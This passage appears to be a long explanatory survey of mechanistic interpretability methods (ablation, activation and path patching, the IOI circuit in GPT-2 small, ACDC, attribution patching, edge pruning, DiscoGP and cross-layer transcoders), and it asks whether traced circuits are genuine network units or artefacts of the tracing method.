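# Whether traced pathways inside neural networks are discrete units or artefacts of the tracing method

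## What is a traced pathway, and what would make it an artefact?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. An automatic training procedure sets its adjustable values, called weights, which number in the billions in large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people design how a model learns but still have to find out what it learns.

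Much of this research produces a diagram of a few of the network's parts joined by arrows. Researchers claim that a signal follows these arrows from input to output when the network performs some task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The diagram usually leaves out most of the network. Researchers disagree about whether it shows a unit that already existed in the network or something that the tracing and drawing produced.

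### The network as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The model then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

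The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. The stream does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the thirtieth layer can still read what the second one wrote.

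This arrangement makes it natural to treat a transformer as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. A pathway is a chain of nodes and edges from input to output. A circuit is a subgraph that its discoverers say carries out a given behaviour.

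Since every component reads from the same stream, every component can in principle affect every component in a later layer. The strength of these connections varies widely, and Elhage and colleagues measure it with "virtual weights". If the matrix $W_O^1$ describes how one layer writes to the stream and $W_I^2$ how a later layer reads from it, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ describes how strongly the later layer reads the earlier layer's output. Heads often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can easily have almost no connection. But ordinary training rarely leaves such a product at exactly zero, so the full graph has strong and weak edges with no gap between them to mark where tracing should stop.

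The number of routes is also enormous. For a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues rewrite the whole model as a sum:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into scores. $A^h$ records which positions head $h$ copies from, and $W_{OV}^h$ what it copies. The symbol $\otimes$ pairs an operation across positions with an operation within each position, and $\mathrm{Id}$ means that nothing moves between positions. Each term is a complete pathway: one runs straight from input to output and the others pass through one head each. Adding layers multiplies the terms. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a route can pass through any one head or none at each layer, which gives $13^{12}$ combinations, about 23 trillion, before anyone counts the MLP layers. (Those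 also spoil the tidy sum, because their nonlinear step does not multiply out.)

A sparse pathway is therefore always a selection, but that alone does not discredit it, because a few routes may account for most of a model's performance. When Elhage and colleagues removed the terms in which one attention head's output passes through a second head, their two-layer model performed almost as well as before. The model was tiny, though, and they expected such terms to matter more in larger ones.

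### Where the idea of a circuit came from

The research behind these diagrams began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined one of them, the classifier InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, where a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations and often a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

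"Zoom In" compares its approach to the microscope, which gave biology a new kind of object to study, the cell. Its three claims are modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and the essay points out that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong. It calls its own claims "deliberately speculative" and offers them both as facts about networks and as advice on how to study networks.

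The best-known example is a pair of mirrored pathways that run through several layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They inhibit each other and then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues found this structure by examining the weights, and they argued that such accounts can be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But they also reported that more direct routes reach the later dog-head neurons without passing through the left and right pathways, and that the curve detectors, another of their examples, have a "long tail of smaller connections" to other features. Their evidence for universality was only anecdotal, chiefly a couple of low-level features that turned up in several image models.

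The comparison with cells is weakest on boundaries. A cell has a membrane whose position the microscopist doesn't choose, but the discoverers of the dog-head circuit set its boundary by leaving out connections they judged too small or too indirect to draw.

Since InceptionV1, most tracing has moved to language models, and the word "circuit" has taken on a broader meaning, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) recounts. It first meant a set of features with the weights between them, and came to mean almost any collection of components with a subset of their connections. The meaning of "edge" has changed too. In *Zoom In*, an edge is a weight between adjacent layers, which can be read directly from the network. In a transformer circuit, an edge is commonly identified by an experiment in which someone alters the signal between two components and the output changes enough to count. Bayat Makou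 and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and add that the definition intentionally depends on the method. A circuit in this sense is a successful summary of the model's behaviour, but the network may or may not contain a part with the same boundaries.

### Two questions in one word

To call something a pathway is to say two things at once, one about its nodes and one about its edges.

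The claim about nodes is that they are natural units. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints" and find no settled answer. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things (they are "polysemantic"), and whole layers seem too coarse. Researchers can train a separate tool to find better units, but those units depend on the tool's training data.

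Each edge in a traced pathway is meant to show that one node influences another when the network handles ordinary inputs, and by roughly how much. An edge can be wrong even when its nodes are right, because two features may become active together in response to the same earlier signal, and a careless tracer will draw an edge between them. An edge can also be real but explain little because the nodes it connects each mix several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

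### Five tests of a discrete unit

Engineers and anatomists have a working idea of a discrete part. The observer did not choose its boundary, the whole needs it, and no other part would do its job as well. People find it again with other samples and tools, and they do not find it in things that lack the mechanism. Each of these criteria can serve as a test of a traced pathway.

A pathway's boundary is the hardest thing to establish in a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines nodes and edges in a way that depends on the architecture, which is a fact about the model, and on the level of detail, which the user chooses. A boundary is therefore more secure if it stays the same when researchers switch from whole layers to single neurons, or lower the cut-off for drawing an edge.

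It is easier to check whether a behaviour needs the circuit. Researchers ablate the circuit by replacing its activations with zero, an average or values from another input, and see whether the behaviour collapses. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, includes this among its checks. Faithfulness is a different test, of whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour while the rest of the network is ablated. A collapse alone doesn't show that the circuit performs the computation. Unplugging a radio silences it, but the power cable doesn't decode the broadcast. If the behaviour survives, the circuit may still be real and contribute to it, because networks have spare routes.

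*MechRL* tests for rival circuits by substituting a random subgraph of the same size, which should fail. This is a weak test because it shows that the choice of edges matters, but a different and equally well-chosen set might work just as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such sets in Pythia, a family of small language models from 2023. Their repeated searches on one copying task returned circuits that had different edges but did not reliably differ in what they computed.

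A circuit recurs in the weak sense if it appears again in the same network under other prompts, settings or search methods. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. A circuit recurs in the strong sense, which *Zoom In* calls universality, if it also appears in other networks. Failing the weak test is much stronger evidence against a pathway being a discrete unit than failing only the strong one, because a pathway found in only one model may still be a discrete part of that model.

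The last test is whether a method finds no pathway where no mechanism exists. It can be run on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism, such as one with random weights. Elhage and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind when they measured how strongly heads connect. They subtracted from each value what random matrices of the same shape would give, and most heads connected less strongly than that. If a method finds equally convincing circuits in a network that has learned nothing, passing the other tests with that method counts for less.

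*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. Its criteria are sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, robustness on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds and across ties in the pruning. The paper's worked example meets most of these but fails both stability tests, so the circuit may be unstable or one of several equally plausible solutions. Mixed results like this should be expected because the tests measure different properties. For example, a pathway can be necessary without being unique, or stable without having a distinct boundary.

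### What an artefact is

A traced pathway is an artefact if the tracing method produced it, in which case it would disappear or change shape under a sounder method. A pathway can be real without being a discrete unit, as when it carries part of a signal and a dozen others carry the rest.

Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had made one of their diagrams sparser than it should have been. The diagram showed connections between the heads of a two-layer model, and only one first-layer head appeared to feed the second layer to any real extent. The software had computed a narrower quantity, which responded strongly to that kind of connection and filtered out others. The original connection was genuine and remains in the corrected diagram, which also shows others. Two of the second-layer heads also rely on another first-layer head.

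Correct software can mislead too, and there are three places where this can happen.

The intervention used in tracing can produce artefacts. Tracing usually means changing an activation and watching the output, and the change may put the network into a state that no real input would cause. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a "reachable activation space" as the set of internal states that inputs from a given domain produce. Setting a component to zero or to an average may move the network outside this space, and the later layers may then behave in ways that have little to do with normal operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that switching between zero, average and resampled values may change the circuit recovered for the same model and task.

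Artefacts can also arise because some methods trace a substitute model, trained to imitate the original in more readable units. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million learned features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That result is dated and concerns one dictionary in one model, but any imperfect substitute may use a pathway that the original lacks, or miss the part of the original that produces the behaviour being traced.

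The last is the pruning and labelling of the diagram. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, removes edges whose measured effect falls below a threshold. When either of two edges could serve the same function, a small difference in the data can decide which one survives, and Bayat Makou and colleagues regard the edges unique to one of their circuits as byproducts of extraction. *MechRL* adds that a search rewarded for faithfulness can find a subgraph that merely exploits the reward. Researchers must then name the nodes, and a name can leave out part of what a node responds to. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If it is labelled "cat", the diagram shows a route through animal features and omits the response to cars.

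## How are pathways traced by changing activations?

Researchers find most pathways in language models by changing an activation, which is the list of numbers a component outputs on a given input, and measuring how much the final answer changes. They developed most of the methods for this between 2022 and 2024 on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The methods are still in use, though the results on that model are now of historical interest.

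### The task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

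They scored the model by its logit difference, here the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". A difference of 0 means the model gives both names the same probability. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores every other word, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average. A circuit found with this score therefore explains the choice between the two names, but not why the model predicts a name at all.

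### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, but researchers disagree about which value should replace the component's activation.

Setting a component's activation to zero, called zero ablation, effectively deletes the component. But if a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information that varies between inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

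They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes information that varies across the reference set while keeping what is constant. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the IOI sentences but contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. An ablated head can still signal that a name should come next, but not which name.

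Resampling, also called interchange ablation, replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on a single other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it by default. Unlike a zero or an average, a resampled value is one the component has actually produced. The combination of activations may still be one that no real input produces, since one component's activation comes from a different input from the others.

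### Activation patching

Activation patching uses resampling to make a controlled comparison between a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, which differ only in the detail that decides the answer. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is then repeated, and the model assigns the two names about equal probability.

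Suppose the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted prompt gives 0. The researcher stores every activation from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt again and overwrites one head's output with the stored value. The later layers recompute as usual. If the logit difference comes out at 3, the patch has recovered

$$\frac{3-0}{4-0} = 75\%$$

of the gap between the two prompts.

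Recovering 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of the computation takes place in that head. If a second head only relays what the first one wrote, patching either of them may recover 75%, so the percentages from separate patches needn't add up to 100. The direction of copying also affects what a patch tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the model needs the original. In the second case, the logit difference may hardly fall if another route can supply the same information.

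The corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition but leaves "Mary" and "John" at the start of the sentence. A head that only registers those two names behaves almost identically on both prompts, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily.

### Path patching

Activation patching finds nodes rather than edges. When a researcher overwrites a head's output, every later component reads the new value, and the experiment can't show which of them passed the change on. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to isolate a single route from a sending head to a chosen receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

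1. Run the model on the original sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on a new sentence, with different names, and store those too.
3. Run the original sentence again with every attention head frozen at its stored value, except the sender, which gets its value from the new sentence. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

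Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through them. If the logit difference falls in the fourth run, the sender must have influenced the receiver without going through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They didn't freeze the MLP layers, however, so a "direct" edge between two heads in their diagram includes any route through the MLPs in between. One arrow may therefore stand for several layers of processing.

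### Tracing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They tested every head's direct route to the final scores and found that only a few had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point is the layer, counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, so the researchers called them Negative Name Movers.

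Wang and colleagues then traced back to what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to decide where to attend, then copies values from there. They examined only the queries, because the values seemed to be plain copies of names and they judged that the keys were unlikely to hold much information about the task. Path patching into the queries picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

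These heads carry two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. The researchers separated them with modified sentences that scrambled or reversed one signal at a time. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. Position has more than twice the effect of identity. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

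Path patching into the values of the S-Inhibition Heads led to four more heads, all active at the second "John". Two of them, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend to the first "John". The other two attend to the word after it. These are induction heads, a known type that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Induction heads need each position to hold a record of the word before it, and another round of path patching found two Previous Token Heads that supply this record. Three heads with similar but blurrier attention patterns, and eight backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are ablated, bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes.

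The evidence for these edges is uneven. Patching, attention patterns and weights all support the account of the Name Movers. For the Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads, Wang and colleagues report that they skipped several checks on the weights for lack of time, and they didn't work out how induction heads produce a position signal. The MLPs are a larger gap, because the model couldn't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were ablated, though it still performed well when any single one of them was.

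If GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time with such a sentence, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". This supports the general account, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of the same test without the circuit.

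### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures of whether they had found the right set of heads. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads outside $C$ are mean-ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which is why researchers often quote its faithfulness as 87%. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised version, $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. This is the same calculation as the 75% in the patching example, applied to a whole circuit. The result also depends on the type of ablation and other settings.

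A faithful circuit may still leave out part of the mechanism. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike as parts of the circuit fail. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

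should be small, where the backslash means "with these nodes ablated". In the imaginary model, ablating the circuit that the researcher found leaves $C$ with nothing, while $M$ still answers correctly through the other one, and the large gap exposes the omission.

Minimality guards against useless parts. For every node $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other nodes such that, once $K$ is gone, losing $v$ makes a real difference:

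$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large. Ablating $K$ first matters because a node with a duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is gone.

The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, but removing some heads changed the score by as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. So the model contains something relevant to the task that the 26 heads don't capture.

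Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who judged circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the smaller one and missed heads that affect the answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has since reported alternative circuits for the same task that also score well.

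### Automating the search

Tracing the IOI circuit took many rounds of experiments and many decisions about where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. The researcher still chooses the task, the corrupted prompts, the level of detail and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm starts with the complete graph and moves backwards from the output, trying to remove each edge in turn. To remove an edge, it replaces the signal on that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt. The edge stays out if

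$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without the edge. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and equals zero only when they match. The method removes an edge if doing so shifts the predictions by less than $\tau$.

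On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. The two methods agree well, but both rely on patching and could share its errors. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

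ACDC makes one pass through the edges and never reconsiders a removal. If either of two edges is enough on its own, it removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The testing order is a setting of the algorithm, and it changed the result in one of the experiments. ACDC also tends to remove components that work against the right answer, since removing them improves the score. On IOI, it never recovered the Negative Name Movers when it used logit difference, and it recovered them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds.

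### Estimating the effect of a patch

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a coding model, has about 3.9 million. Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each edge by estimating each patch's effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and their version is known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

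The estimate relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output score changes for a small change in an activation. If an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the effect of patching it on a score $L$ is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward run, the same calculation that training uses, supplies the gradients for all the edges at once. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps as many as the researcher chooses.

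The formula approximates the network's response with a straight line whose slope is measured at the clean prompt, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the logit difference rises by 0.8 for each unit of some activation until the activation reaches 5, and stays at 4 above that. The activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so a real patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so the estimate is $(0-10) \times 0 = 0$, and EAP ranks an edge that determines the answer among the least important.

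EAP can't use KL divergence, a common score that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. Before any patching, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a patched copy is zero, which is its minimum. The gradient at a smooth minimum is always zero, so every gradient EAP computed would be zero.

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches on a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$, where 1 would be perfect), and the estimates tended to exaggerate the effects. EAP still recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of their three tasks, which is possible because inaccurate estimates can still rank the important edges near the top.

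### Averaging the gradient

Hanna and colleagues dealt with flat gradients by using an older technique, integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example above, five evenly spaced points would put the activation at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slopes there are 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.32, so the estimate becomes $(0-10) \times 0.32 = -3.2$. The true change is −4, and more points would bring the estimate closer to it.

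Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $\partial z_v$ refers to the receiver's input, and $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts as token vectors. Hanna and colleagues set $m$ to 5. The method blends the prompts themselves and lets the blend run through the network, so it doesn't move each edge's activation along a straight line as the example does. The score therefore remains an approximation even with many steps. Because blended prompts have non-zero gradients, EAP-IG can use KL divergence.

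On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement. EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, although that edge is essential to the task, and its circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 edges. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patches quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of real patches more accurately than EAP. Hanna and colleagues attribute its more faithful circuits to better scores for the few edges that matter most. Researchers therefore still need to confirm an edge in an EAP-IG graph with a real patch.

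### Learning the subgraph

Both kinds of edge attribution patching judge edges one at a time, with the rest of the network intact. An edge's importance can change once thousands of others are gone. Learned masks address this by adjusting all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's weights alone and give each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a dial $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then computes

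$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of an earlier component and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A dial at 1 lets the real signal through, and a dial at 0 patches the edge. Training turns the dials to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the total number of open edges down towards a target. At the end, a cut-off rounds each dial to 0 or 1.

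Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on a varied set of IOI sentences. Each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

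Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing. Edge Pruning has an advantage because it trains directly on the measure in the table, but the researchers tested the circuits on sentences that the search hadn't used.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B with a logic task. When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges reached 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. A separate search, using prompts with worked examples, found a circuit of 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first circuit. They caution that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

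DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges and sets whatever it removes to zero. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The faithfulness term rises when the subgraph fails to give the full model's answer, and the sparsity term rises with the number of weights and edges the subgraph keeps. The completeness term pushes everything outside the subgraph towards random guessing. Wang and colleagues used "completeness" differently, comparing the circuit with the model after damaging both in the same way.

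Yu and colleagues object to patching because the substituted activations still contain some useful information. When they removed everything outside the circuit, circuits found by earlier patching methods performed near chance. Their own subgraphs kept almost all of the model's accuracy and relied heavily on attention heads in the lower layers, which earlier circuit studies had largely overlooked.

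The two sides of this dispute measure different things. Mean ablation and patching leave the general machinery running, such as whatever makes the model predict a name next, and isolate the part that determines whether the name is Mary or John. A subgraph that has to work with everything else set to zero must also contain the general machinery, and training has fitted it to those conditions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reserves "circuit" for the patched kind and calls a subgraph that also works by itself a "sheaf". Neither boundary is more correct in itself, since each depends on what the researcher chose to hold constant.

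### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all of these methods, though for different purposes. They use attribution patching and learned masks for most large-scale searches. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares methods on a standard set of models and tasks, found that these two families locate circuits better than the alternatives. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, where the most effective additions were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

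Researchers are still correcting the gradient estimates, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the rate at which the gradient changes. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) extends DiscoGP from text models to models that process sound. ACDC is still the standard example of automated search, as in the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes it among the main methods alongside EAP, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. That paper reports its main results on GPT-2 because no other model works with all the earlier methods. Path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes in its review of the field, is still the way to test one particular route.

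Finding the subgraph is the most automated step. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that working out what the components do, as Wang and colleagues did when they identified the Name Movers, still largely requires human analysis. It introduces a benchmark to test whether AI agents can do this instead.

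## How does an attribution graph draw a path from prompt to answer?

Patching gives researchers a list of heads and layers, but they still have to work out what each one does. Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to avoid that problem. Researchers train a substitute for some of the model's layers, built from units that are easier to label, then trace how those units produce one answer to one prompt and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and evaluates it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced.

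### Replacing the MLP layers

The units are features, because single neurons are often polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A transcoder tries to pull the concepts apart. It is a separate network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained one for each layer and showed how to attribute a feature's activity to earlier features. (Whether these features are natural units is a separate question.)

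Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all the features so far write there:

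$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

This design uses a cross-layer transcoder because models often strengthen the same piece of information over many layers, and separate transcoders for each layer then learn near-copies of the same feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1.

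Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term penalises any difference from the real MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$. The second penalises every active feature. Because tanh rises and then levels off at 1, this penalty is close to a count of active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets how soon it levels off. $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one, a choice that affects which pathways appear.

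The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

In the replacement model, the transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers, and the attention layers stay the same. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Including easier predictions would probably have raised the match rate.

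### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

Because a substitute whose predictions differ from the original model's half the time is a poor guide to it, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add that gap back as a constant. They also copy the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original run and hold them fixed. The attention patterns set how much each position copies from every other, and the normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer.

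The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt because the transcoder's error is added back. Even a transcoder with no features would match after this correction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

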